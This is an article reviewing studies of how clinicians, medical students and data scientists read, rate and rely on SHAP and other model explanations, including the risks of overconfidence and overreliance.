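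Participants understood the bar chart's content better than a counterfactual explanation or the model's structure. They were also more likely to infer things from it that it didn't show, and those who did tended to be overconfident. The chart closely resembles SHAP's global bar chart, which also omits the direction of each feature's effect, but it was not itself a SHAP plot.

Experts make mistakes too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) first watched 11 data scientists use either SHAP or the plots of a generalized additive model, which has one curve per feature. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only 4 of the 11 noticed anything wrong with the spike. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated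 their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

One SHAP user admitted to not fully understanding the scores but carried on, reasoning that the tool was popular and that log-odds were perhaps easier to judge than predictions.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and asked them what the plots' axes meant. For the plot explaining a single prediction, 5.6% described the score axis accurately and another 16.4% did so partly. About 23% repeated the axis title, and 54.6% did not understand the axis, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or the true outcomes. These figures combine users of both tools. The survey took 44 minutes, so some people who repeated the title may have known more than they wrote, but that doesn't explain the wrong answers.

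About half of the participants saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. SHAP users also read their plots less accurately than users of the additive model. The additive model's curves have a simpler meaning, but its plots also looked different, so the study doesn't show which difference explains the gap in accuracy.

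*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports a small test of the second conclusion. A judge, apparently a language model, saw the inputs and SHAP scores of a forecasting model and predicted whether the output would rise, fall or stay about the same after a change to an influential feature. It was right 53% of the time. Always answering "rise" would have been right 47% of the time, so the scores gave it little help. The test doesn't measure how well a doctor would do.

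### Medical students and a simpler method

In the most relevant test for medicine, *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1. Occlusion-1 resets one feature to a baseline value, leaves the others alone, and measures how much the prediction changes. Many readers assume SHAP does this.

Ninety-four members of the public and 69 medical students read about fictional patients whose symptoms might indicate cancer of the gullet or stomach, along with the risk estimated by QCancer, a British risk calculator. Everyone saw SHAP charts for some patients and Occlusion-1 results for others. Half the participants got the Occlusion-1 results as charts and half as text.

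One example was a 65-year-old woman with a predicted risk of 31.9%. Occlusion-1 attributed 30.8 percentage points to her difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to her age, 22.1 to her indigestion and 17.7 to her heavy smoking. Each figure correctly shows how much her predicted risk would change without that factor. Without the difficulty swallowing, for instance, it would be about 1%. But the six figures in her explanation add up to 108 points, more than three times her predicted risk. SHAP scores do add up, but they don't show how much the risk would change without a given factor, so readers have to give up one property or the other.

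Rago and colleagues tested understanding by asking participants to choose the correct description of a feature's percentage from four options. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The percentages below are converted from the odds they report.

| | SHAP | Occlusion-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public, correct description | 32% | 24% |
| Medical students, correct description | 24% | 39% |

The medical students did no better than chance on SHAP, even though each chart came with a short description of what the percentages meant. They did somewhat better on Occlusion-1, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The test was also hard, because the correct answer for SHAP was the vague phrase "a representative importance", while one of the wrong answers, the portion of the risk associated with the feature, sounds like a fair summary.

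The same students had little trouble reading the charts, and 86% of them named the most important feature correctly at least three times out of four.

### Feeling that one understands

The medical students rated their understanding of the SHAP charts at an average of 6.2 out of 10, which is moderately confident, although they couldn't pick out the definition. They rated their understanding of the Occlusion-1 charts at 6.8 and of the text at 6.7. Members of the public gave 5.6 for SHAP charts, 5.5 for Occlusion-1 charts and 6.6 for the text.

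Only the Occlusion-1 text was clearly ahead of the SHAP charts in both groups. Rago and colleagues did not test a text version of SHAP because they could not find a wording that was both faithful and readable. Some of the preference for Occlusion-1 may therefore be due to the text format.

Self-ratings were a weak guide to tested understanding in other studies too. In the loan study by Kaufman and colleagues, self-rated and tested understanding had a correlation of only 0.33, so one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Kaur and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.49, between data scientists' confidence and their accuracy at reading the plots.

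Most evidence from practising clinicians is self-reported. In *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues (2022) built a model to identify people with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles, who have a low quality of life. The model used only three features: the patient's age at onset, their difficulty breathing when lying flat, and their caregiver's employment before becoming a caregiver. The explanation was a SHAP force plot, which shows the scores as segments of a single bar.

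The researchers invited all 28 staff of a Dublin clinic to review the system, and eight replied. Five agreed that the display helped them understand the predictions and three were neutral. Three of the eight agreed that the output would help them justify a decision to patients or colleagues. The sample was small, and the survey didn't test whether anyone read the plot correctly.

One respondent asked for a short text on how the three features influenced "the patient's QoL" (quality of life). SHAP scores describe influence on the prediction, so this clinician may have been reading them causally. Antoniadi and colleagues replaced the force plot with a bar chart and added a written description of each feature's effect, but they did not survey the staff again.

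Other clinical papers offer even less. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave the SHAP explanations average ratings between 3.6 and 4.6, again without a test. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, several heart clinicians found the axis labels and units unclear until someone explained them. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* warns that untrained people can misinterpret SHAP, and acknowledges that it did not evaluate how clinicians understood its explanations.

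### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that model suppliers check which conclusions each explanation supports and print the findings next to it. They call the result an explanation card.

For SHAP, the software plots the scores of the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data for each feature, marks the patient's own score in red, and adds a trend line. If neighbours of the same age have very different scores, the doctor can see at once that the first conclusion is wrong.

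The software then varies only the age of each patient in the group and plots how the prediction changes as a curve. It shifts each curve to pass through that patient's dot. Two dotted lines mark the highest and lowest curves at every age, and the space between them is the envelope. In an additive model the curves coincide, so the envelope has no width.

In the invented angina example, the curve for the 43-year-old with angina starts at −1 and drops to −5 at age 53. The curve for the 43-year-old without angina starts at −5 and climbs to +7. Across all four patients, the envelope is 12 points wide at both ages, while the average score rises by only 8 points from age 43 to 53. A doctor could not tell from this card whether being older would raise or lower a given patient's predicted risk.

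When the envelope is narrow, the second and third conclusions are approximately right for this group of patients. When it is wide, the doctor learns that the plot doesn't show how the prediction changes with age. The card still doesn't answer the original question of what would happen if this patient were older. The software has already calculated this patient's curve to draw the envelope, so the card could easily include it.

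The sample card has other weaknesses. Its "local region" covers men aged 29 to 62 with resting blood pressures from 112 to 160, and few doctors would consider all of them similar. It also gives the patient's predicted score as 0.565, which a reader could easily mistake for a 56.5% risk. If the score is in log-odds, the risk is about 64%.

No one has yet tested these cards on clinicians. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, including studies of how often people draw the three conclusions. They concede that the SHAP card is more technical than their card for counterfactual explanations, and hope someone will develop a simpler version. The dotted lines come from the same kind of curve as the ceteris-paribus profiles that people found hard to read in the loan study, and a full card has a separate plot for every feature.

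## What do clinicians say about SHAP explanations?

Clinicians mostly like SHAP. When asked to choose the best of several kinds of explanation, they usually pick SHAP, even in groups where some people don't know what a SHAP value is.

### What clinicians asked for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten doctors at a Toronto children's hospital for *What Clinicians Want*, before there was a tool for the doctors to try. Six worked in intensive care and four in the emergency department. Each doctor imagined a prediction that contradicted their own judgement. The intensive care doctors imagined an alarm for a cardiac arrest they had not suspected, and the emergency doctors imagined a high-risk score for a patient who looked well.

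The doctors wanted to know which features drove the prediction, both for the individual patient and for patients in general, so that they could compare them with their own reasoning. SHAP can show both. They also wanted to know how certain the model was, which SHAP scores don't show. When an alarm went off, they wanted to know which change in the patient's condition had led to it, and SHAP can show this only if the model's inputs capture that change. They saw little point in highlighting age if the next step would be the same at any age. They liked the idea of seeing examples of similar past patients when working out a diagnosis, but not in an emergency.

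Clinicians saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. A persuasive explanation can help justify a decision even when the prediction is wrong, so it may not help a clinician catch errors.

Most of the ten doctors already knew about clinical machine learning or did research on it. The interviewers also suggested several of the options themselves. For example, they asked whether seeing the top measurements behind a prediction would be useful, and few doctors would say no to that. The alerts were hypothetical, so the answers show what doctors expected to want, which may differ from what they would use.

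### SHAP against the alternatives

In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) showed 11 Dutch clinicians a toy example with three kinds of explanation: a SHAP bar chart, a counterfactual (the smallest change to the inputs that would change the prediction), and a short list of weighted rules that served as the model itself. The clinicians came from fields including surgery, cancer care and general practice, and each received an information sheet before a half-hour interview.

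Most of the clinicians preferred SHAP because they could understand it at a glance, but its simplicity made some doubt it. One found it almost "not believable" for a complex decision, and another asked whether it was really that simple. The counterfactuals took a little longer to understand. The rules made the prediction more believable, but two clinicians said a long list of them could be too complicated to use on the spot. Two of the ten clinicians who discussed the methods said they might prefer SHAP's charts because they already knew similar ones.

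*Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist, all in Germany. A model had used seven blood values from a real patient to estimate the risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. Participants saw three explanations of this prediction, after brief guidance on how to read each one. The explanations were a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals, and an "anchor", which is a rule stating conditions under which the model makes this prediction. The anchor used only two of the blood values.

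| Number of participants (of 15) who | SHAP | Counterfactuals | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ranked it first | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| said it helped them understand the prediction | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| said it matched their own reasoning | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| misunderstood it or were unsure what part of it meant | 7 | 6 | 4 |

All but the first row come from open-ended answers that the researchers sorted into categories, so small differences mean little. Still, the most popular explanation also left the most people unsure about something, such as what a SHAP value is. Several people mistook the three counterfactual rows for one patient's readings over time. A cardiologist also worried that a scenario with higher haemoglobin might prompt someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment.

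Participants also said the SHAP chart lacked some information. A nurse wanted normal ranges. One cardiologist said that a steep rise in a blood value can matter more than its current level, and another said that a risk of 83% meant little without knowing whether it had just risen tenfold. SHAP's critics point to much the same gaps, but clinicians can agree with them and still prefer SHAP to the other explanations. Eight of the 15 participants wanted a combination of explanations, and one suggested showing SHAP by default and the counterfactuals on a click.

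Both interview studies used a single example, but *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) used 50 real COVID-19 patients. Ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine, watched a training video and then reviewed ten patients each. Two models predicted whether a patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. For one model, the doctors saw a SHAP chart and a small decision tree made by AraucanaXAI. They also saw the other model, a Bayesian network, which maps how the features and the outcome depend on one another and so needs no separate explanation.

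SHAP had the highest ratings for both ease of understanding and help with the decision. The infectious disease doctors chose it as the best explanation for 72% of their cases. The emergency doctors chose it for 44% and the decision tree for 36%. One of them liked that the trees resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors use. Two doctors who thought aloud as they worked spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree.

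Two doctors, one from each specialty, rated the explanations for each patient. No pair reached even moderate agreement on any of the three methods, so one doctor's rating is a poor guide to another's.

In 100 reviews, the doctors agreed with the prediction 86% of the time, although the researchers had chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the doctors accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones.

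This looks like overreliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong, but the study can't establish how much SHAP contributed. The doctors gave their verdict after seeing all three explanations, and the study had no comparison group that saw no explanations. They also saw the five correct predictions first, which may have increased their trust. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had decided during the pandemic. Some of those patients were probably borderline, so agreeing with the model was not always a mistake.

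### When two explanations conflict

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked whether clinicians mind when explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them two patients whose deterioration a model had correctly predicted. Two unnamed methods each listed the three main factors behind the alert. For the first patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that set off the alarm, which the other method left out. For the second, both listed the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently.

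The conflicts did not worry the clinicians much. They said they would assess the patient themselves regardless of the explanation, and one doctor pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. Six said they would trust an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. A few were more concerned, and three warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

That attitude makes sense for an alert that means "go and look at this patient". It would be riskier with a model that recommends treatment, because the reason for a patient's decline can determine which treatment is right. One senior doctor would trust the tool to list which patients to see first but not to choose a drug or a dose.

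A more serious limitation is that the researchers showed clinicians only correct alerts. On a real ward, nobody knows at the time whether an alert is correct, and a strange or contradictory explanation may be one of the few signs that it is wrong. The interviews couldn't test whether clinicians would notice such a sign. The explanation methods were also unnamed, so the result applies to explanations in general rather than to SHAP in particular.

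Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and matter less once clinicians have seen it perform well. This is plausible but mostly a forecast, because none of the 14 clinicians had used an AI-based decision support tool. Eleven had used other kinds, and three had never used a computer-based one. Three of the eight Dutch clinicians who discussed trust with Röber and colleagues had a similar view. They said trust comes automatically once a device has passed testing and certification, much as doctors trust laboratory equipment without knowing how it works.

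### Popular and still hard to interpret

Some clinicians find SHAP hard to interpret. In *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 studies of hospital staff's views on systems with explanations. In four of them, participants had difficulty with SHAP plots or values. Clinicians in a sepsis study called a SHAP plot "confusing and not really self-explaining" and complained that it had too many dots. In a study of a neurosurgical intensive care unit, one clinician said of the SHAP values, "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician".

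Opinions differed partly because people saw different plots. The plot with too many dots was probably a beeswarm, which covers many patients at once. The German cardiologists saw a bar chart of seven familiar blood values for one patient. Preparation matters too. The Dutch, German and Italian studies all taught participants how to read the explanations before asking for their opinions, and a busy hospital may not provide that training.

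Clinicians' preference for SHAP also depends on the alternatives. They preferred it to a dense table of numbers, a rule with only two blood values, and a Bayesian network that the two doctors who thought aloud often skipped. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a diabetes study in which practitioners found SHAP informative but too complex. They preferred simpler bar charts that compared the patient's data with other patients' and suggested what to do.

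The word "interpret" also covers two different skills. Clinicians praise SHAP because they can quickly see which features matter most. Critics are concerned with understanding what the scores mean, which is much harder. The medical students tested by Rago and colleagues found the top feature easily but did no better than chance at defining its score. In the German interviews, few participants asked in any detail what a SHAP value was. The researchers suggest that clinicians may not need much technical training. But the lack of questions could also be a sign of misunderstanding, since people who think a chart is obvious have no reason to ask.

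SHAP has difficulty meeting some of the requests that Van Dort and colleagues collected from clinicians. Percentages that were negative or didn't add up to 100 confused clinicians, but SHAP scores are often negative and seldom add up to 100. Clinicians also wanted to see which features they could change, and one dismissed a history of hypertension because nobody can change it. A designer could easily remove unchangeable features from the plot, but the remaining bars still wouldn't show which treatment would help. Van Dort and colleagues report that clinicians commonly used the features in an explanation to decide what to change for the patient, although most of the explanations weren't designed for this.

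### Small groups, mostly surveys

Gambetti and colleagues collected 31 studies in which people, mostly clinicians, evaluated explanations in medical decision support. All came from highly ranked conferences or journals, and 12 used SHAP. Sixteen studies used surveys, five had participants think aloud, four used interviews, one used a focus group, and five combined methods. The studies had 3 to 116 participants, with a median of about 16, and only nine had at least 30.

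Sixteen people can be enough to learn what clinicians complain about, but they can easily miss a rare and dangerous misreading. If one clinician in 20 misreads a plot in a certain way, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 will.

Percentages from such small groups are also imprecise. Twelve of the 15 German participants (80%) put SHAP first. If they were a random sample of heart specialists, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. The sample was not random, though, because the researchers recruited through professional networks and referrals. Even 52% would mean most heart specialists preferred SHAP, but only for one patient and over two particular alternatives.

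Gambetti and colleagues classify clinicians' views as positive in 20 of the 31 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. These counts may reflect real approval, but they may also reflect politeness, since many of the studies tested a tool that the researchers had developed themselves. Röber and colleagues also point out that people with an interest in the subject are more likely to agree to an interview. The labels are also crude, since the neurosurgical study in which a clinician protested about not being a mathematician counts as neutral.

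### What a preference rating cannot show

In the German interviews, the researchers asked participants what they could learn from the explanation about how reliable the prediction was. They counted the answers about SHAP from nine of the 15 participants as positive. But SHAP scores are the same whether the prediction is right or wrong, so these nine seem to have thought the chart showed reliability when it doesn't. In a satisfaction study, such answers count in SHAP's favour.

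Clinicians also tend to give higher ratings to explanations that match what they already believe. One of the German cardiologists was pleased to see NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, at the top of the SHAP chart because that was the expected answer. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, clinicians gave their highest average rating to an item about fit with clinical knowledge. Twelve of the 14 Australians linked trust in a tool to whether it fitted their own thinking.

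*Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification* treats experts' agreement with explanations as validation. Nine laboratory staff looked at 18 images of blood cells, each with a prediction and a SHAP-based explanation, and judged whether the explanation matched their own reasoning. On average, they agreed or somewhat agreed 97% of the time. This shows that experts found the explanations plausible, but not that the explanations described the model correctly.

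An explanation can seem plausible to clinicians without accurately describing the model. For example, one pneumonia model treated asthma as protective, and most doctors would rate an accurate SHAP plot of that model as implausible. They would probably give a better rating to a false explanation that left out asthma and listed age and blood pressure, though it would hide the model's most dangerous fault.

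Clinicians' approval of an explanation may also be unrelated to whether the prediction is right. Suppose a heart failure model makes 100 predictions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and NT-proBNP is the top feature for 90% of the right predictions and 90% of the wrong ones. A cardiologist who approves every explanation with NT-proBNP at the top will approve explanations for 72 right predictions and 18 wrong ones. Of these 90 predictions, 80% are right, the same share as among all 100.

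If NT-proBNP were at the top for only 9 of the 20 wrong predictions, the cardiologist would approve 81 predictions, 89% of them correct. So checking an explanation against medical knowledge helps only if wrong predictions tend to have less medically plausible explanations than correct ones. Asking clinicians whether they like an explanation doesn't measure this difference.

Clinicians can't reject every surprising explanation, because some reveal something new. A clinician in the neurosurgical study wondered whether an unfamiliar marker that a system kept naming was "utter nonsense" or something doctors had not known. According to Van Dort and colleagues, that study found that developers wanted explanations to reveal new knowledge, while clinicians wanted confirmation of what they already knew. Röber and colleagues warn that a simple explanation is especially risky when it fits the reader's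 expectations, because it may leave out the details that would have raised doubts.

Ratings of trust have a similar problem. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports in which a language model had put SHAP results for single heartbeats into words. Eleven said the reports increased their trust in the model, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. But more trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable, and the survey didn't test whether trust fell when the model was wrong. The researchers describe the survey as formative feedback rather than clinical validation.

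In a neurology study that Gambetti and colleagues summarize, clinicians who found the explanations clearer tended to do worse at the task. This is only a correlation, and the study compared several kinds of explanation.

A more informative study would include wrong predictions and false explanations and test whether the ratings dropped. Bergomi and colleagues recommend recording each clinician's decision before and after every explanation, so researchers can see what the explanation changed.

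## Do attribution explanations improve clinical decisions?

Experiments on explanations measure up to four outcomes: how often clinicians accept the model's advice, how confident they are, how often their decisions are right, and how often they catch the model's errors. One can rise while another falls.

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice that is right for 80 of 100 patients. Doctors who see only the prediction accept 85% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. The hospital then adds explanations that make all the advice more persuasive, and the doctors accept 95% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice.

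| | Prediction alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 8 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 76 | 80 |

Accuracy rises by 4 percentage points, but the doctors catch half as many errors. With a model that is right for only 60 of 100 patients, the same habits would lower accuracy from 67% to 65%. A persuasive explanation can lead doctors to trust wrong advice, a danger Bergomi and colleagues call the "white box paradox."

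To measure an explanation's effect, a study also has to compare doctors' decisions when they see a prediction alone with their decisions when they see the same prediction plus an explanation. If doctors instead decide unaided and then see the prediction and explanation together, the prediction could account for any improvement.

### Weight of advice

Weight of advice measures how far people move towards a recommendation:

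$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|F - I|}{|A - I|}$$

Here $I$ is a person's initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is the final estimate. Suppose a nurse estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack at 40%, the model's advice is 100%, and the nurse then raises the estimate to 55%. The nurse has moved 15 of the 60 points towards the advice, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the nurse ignored the advice, and 1 means that the nurse adopted it completely.

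The formula does not account for the direction of the change, so a nurse who dropped from 40% to 25% would also score 0.25. The same change also scores higher when the first estimate is closer to the advice. If the advice is 100%, a rise of 10 points scores 0.125 when the first estimate is 20% and 0.5 when it is 80%.

*Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) used this measure with 28 healthcare workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each participant estimated the heart attack risk of two similar patients from their past diagnoses. They saw only the model's suggestion for one patient and also saw an explanation for the other, in random order, which isolated the explanation's effect.

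The explanation came from Doctor XAI, not SHAP. It highlighted the past diagnoses that had influenced the model's output, showed missing diagnoses that would have changed it, and summarized both in words.

The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0 without it. At those medians, a participant who started at 40% would have ended at about 59% with the explanation and stayed at 40% without it. Yet the explanation made no significant difference to participants' confidence, stated trust in the system or intention to use it. Many were unhappy with the explanation, and one doctor complained that it made the decision "a lengthy and arduous process".

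At least half of the participants in the experiment ignored the model's correct advice when it came without an explanation, so the explanation probably helped them. However, the model was right about every patient, so the study can't show whether they would have followed wrong advice just as readily.

### A SHAP chart and two planted errors

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, included wrong advice in their study and used SHAP to explain the advice. They tested CORONET, a tool that helps decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. It gives each patient a severity score from 0 to 3 and recommends discharge for scores below 1.

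Twenty-three health professionals decided whether to admit ten invented patients. For the first five, they saw the score and the recommendation. For the other five, they also saw a SHAP bar chart and a scatter plot of past patients' scores, coloured by outcome.

This comparison only partly isolates the effect of the explanation. Participants saw the prediction throughout, but they saw explanations only for a second set of patients, when they had had more practice. The SHAP chart and the scatter plot also appeared together, so the study can't separate their effects.

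Adding the explanation did not significantly change participants' satisfaction, trust or understanding of the model, though a study of only 23 people could have missed a modest change. With the explanation, six participants found the tool more helpful for making safe decisions and six found it less helpful, while five felt more reassured and eight felt less so. The most favourable result was that 12 found the explanation made the tool more helpful when they were unsure what to do, but this change, too, was just short of statistical significance.

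In each half of the experiment, the researchers included one patient for whom CORONET wrongly recommended discharge. Both patients needed admission because of recent chemotherapy, but CORONET accounts only for the severity of COVID-19. When participants saw only the score, 15 of the 23 wrongly discharged the first patient. When they also saw the explanation, 11 wrongly discharged the second. When CORONET's recommendation was right, participants made the correct decision almost 90% of the time.

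Wysocki and colleagues suggest that explanations may reduce overreliance. But the results for the two patients differ by only four people, and the second patient's problem may have been easier to spot. The SHAP chart could not have listed the complications of chemotherapy, so a clinician had to notice that they were missing.

The researchers also recorded how long each decision took.

| Median time per patient | Score only | With explanation |
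|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed with the model | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Participant disagreed with the model | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

With explanations, participants agreed with the model faster and disagreed with it more slowly, but only the faster agreement was statistically significant. Wysocki and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias in the faster agreement, since explanations may reassure people who already agree with the model. They interpret the slower disagreement as a sign that explanations make people think longer before overruling it. Practice could also explain the faster agreement, because participants always assessed the patients with explanations last. Practice would not explain the slower disagreement, which could be due to chance.

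Participants worked online without supervision, and nine of them took less than six minutes to decide about all ten patients. That pace may be realistic for a busy hospital, but it left them little time to study a SHAP chart.

### When the prediction and explanation arrive together

A pilot study for the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, shows why isolating the explanation's effect matters. Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, asked eight clinicians to judge whether ten synthetic patients were at high or low risk of a heart attack. The clinicians first decided unaided, then saw a neural network's prediction, its confidence and a LIME explanation all at once, and could change their answers.

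Before they saw the model's output, most of the clinicians were right about all five high-risk patients but only one of the five low-risk patients. The model was right about four in each group. The majority disagreed with the model about six patients and switched to its answer for five.

Four of the five switches appear to have been corrections and the other a mistake, which would have taken the majority from six right answers to nine. In the mistaken switch, the majority accepted the model's low-risk prediction for a patient they had correctly called high-risk. The explanation for that prediction emphasized that the patient had no angina, atrial fibrillation or chronic kidney disease. Those are medically sensible reasons to predict low risk, so they may have made the wrong prediction more convincing.

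All eight clinicians said the explanations increased their confidence. But the accuracy gain could have come entirely from seeing the prediction, which was right more often than they were. Alattal and colleagues call local explanations "essential" for improving clinicians' trust, but their design can't show how much the explanations contributed.

The choice of patients also made the model's advice look safer than it was. In the ten-patient pilot, four out of five of the neural network's high-risk predictions were correct, compared with only 43% in the researchers' wider tests. Clinicians who learned to trust these predictions in the pilot would have been wrong more often than right if they had followed them in the wider tests.

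Lundberg and others introduced Prescience in 2018 to predict low blood oxygen during surgery. According to *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, it uses standard operating-room sensors and explains the risk factors in real time. An experiment that compared anaesthetists with and without the whole system would measure the combined value of the warning and the explanation, so even a large improvement would not show that the explanation was necessary.

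A 2023 study of sepsis treatment by Sivaraman and colleagues compared AI recommendations with and without explanations. According to *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, clinicians rated the AI as more useful, and as giving them more confidence, when its recommendations came with feature explanations. In think-aloud sessions, they found comparisons with alternative treatments especially persuasive.

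That comparison isolates the explanation's effect on ratings of usefulness and confidence. These ratings don't show that explanations improve the quality of decisions, although *Prescribing a dose of transparency* presents the study as evidence of this.

### Eight versions of SHAP

The largest of these experiments on SHAP focused on fraud review rather than medicine. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recorded 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets: one on card fraud, two on lending, one on income and one on health risks in pregnancy.

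Participants saw a model's risk score, decided whether each case was a risk, and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. Most reviews included an explanation from one of the eight versions of SHAP, and the rest had none. Each explanation was a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP scores, along with short automatically generated statements such as "Age value of 70 is high".

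The researchers assigned the versions at random, did not tell participants which one they saw, and kept the rest of the screen the same. They also adjusted for the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience. These controls isolate the explanation's effect much better than the clinical studies of SHAP do.

The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The first two columns compare each version of the explanation with showing none. The third compares each version with the average explanation, since participants could not rate the clarity of an explanation they didn't see.

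| How the version fills in unknown features | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reference cases (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each value from a different case | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Matching cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Any value in the feature's range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
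| Counterfactual cases | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Cases with a chosen level of predicted risk | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version of the explanation significantly improved accuracy, and none made the slowest decisions reliably faster. Confidence rose most with the conditional, counterfactual and average-value versions. If participants without an explanation felt strongly confident half the time, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to 61%.

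The study found no significant gain in accuracy from either version of SHAP, but its results are uncertain enough that there could have been one. If people are right 75% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy could be anywhere from about 61% to 77% with interventional SHAP, and from about 71% to 84% with the version that takes each value from a different case. A large benefit from interventional SHAP is therefore unlikely, but the study can't rule out a useful one from the other version.

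The effect on confidence also depended on the version of SHAP. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations "consistently" increased confidence, and all eight odds ratios are above 1. But the increase for interventional SHAP was small enough to be due to chance, so the warning about higher confidence applies more clearly to conditional SHAP.

Some of the charts that raised confidence often showed the wrong feature as most important. The researchers used neural networks to estimate SHAP values quickly. In their technical tests, the estimated top feature matched the one from a fuller calculation 63% of the time for conditional SHAP, 53% for the counterfactual version and 80% for interventional SHAP. The conditional and counterfactual charts, which were the least accurate, raised participants' confidence the most. Inaccuracy was probably not the reason, because the average-value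 version also raised confidence and its top feature matched 83% of the time.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, or overreliance on automated advice. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to worry about this bias, but it isn't a direct measure of it. A direct test would compare how often people followed wrong scores with and without an explanation.

The study also tested whether standard technical measures of explanation quality predicted people's reactions. None was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Confidence was lower with explanations that concentrated the scores on a few features, although designers often assume these are easier to use. Developers therefore can't use such measures alone to choose the best SHAP version for users.

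It is uncertain how well these results carry over to hospitals. Only the pregnancy data were medical, and the study does not report testing clinicians. Doctors know far more about blood tests than most people know about a stranger's credit history, so they might be better at spotting a suspicious explanation. But many participants knew machine learning and Shapley values well, and the explanations still didn't make them more accurate.

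### Heatmaps and other explanations of images

Several medical imaging studies compare predictions shown with and without explanations, though they test related methods rather than SHAP charts of patient data. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons and trainees to grade brain tumours from 25 scans as either glioblastoma, the highest grade of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma.

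For each scan, the surgeons first answered alone. They then saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. Finally, they saw a heatmap of the regions that had influenced the prediction and could change their answer again.

| Stage | Average accuracy | Average number right (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon alone | 82.5% | 20.6 |
| After the prediction | 87.7% | 21.9 |
| After the heatmap | 88.5% | 22.1 |

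The prediction significantly improved accuracy, but adding the heatmap did not significantly improve it further. The model alone was right 88% of the time, about as often as the surgeons working with it. The surgeons changed their answers only when its prediction differed from theirs, and their decisions became more like the model's.

Jin and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps didn't help because they gave no explicit reasons. A highlighted region shows where the model found its evidence, but not which characteristic of the tumour suggests a high grade. The order may also have mattered, because the surgeons had already answered twice before they saw the heatmap and may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

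The surgeons also rated how well each heatmap agreed with their own judgement, from 0 to 10. In the published examples, one heatmap for a correct prediction averaged 3.1, while one for a wrong prediction averaged 4.1. Poor agreement with the surgeons' judgement is therefore not a reliable sign of an error. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate different combinations, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

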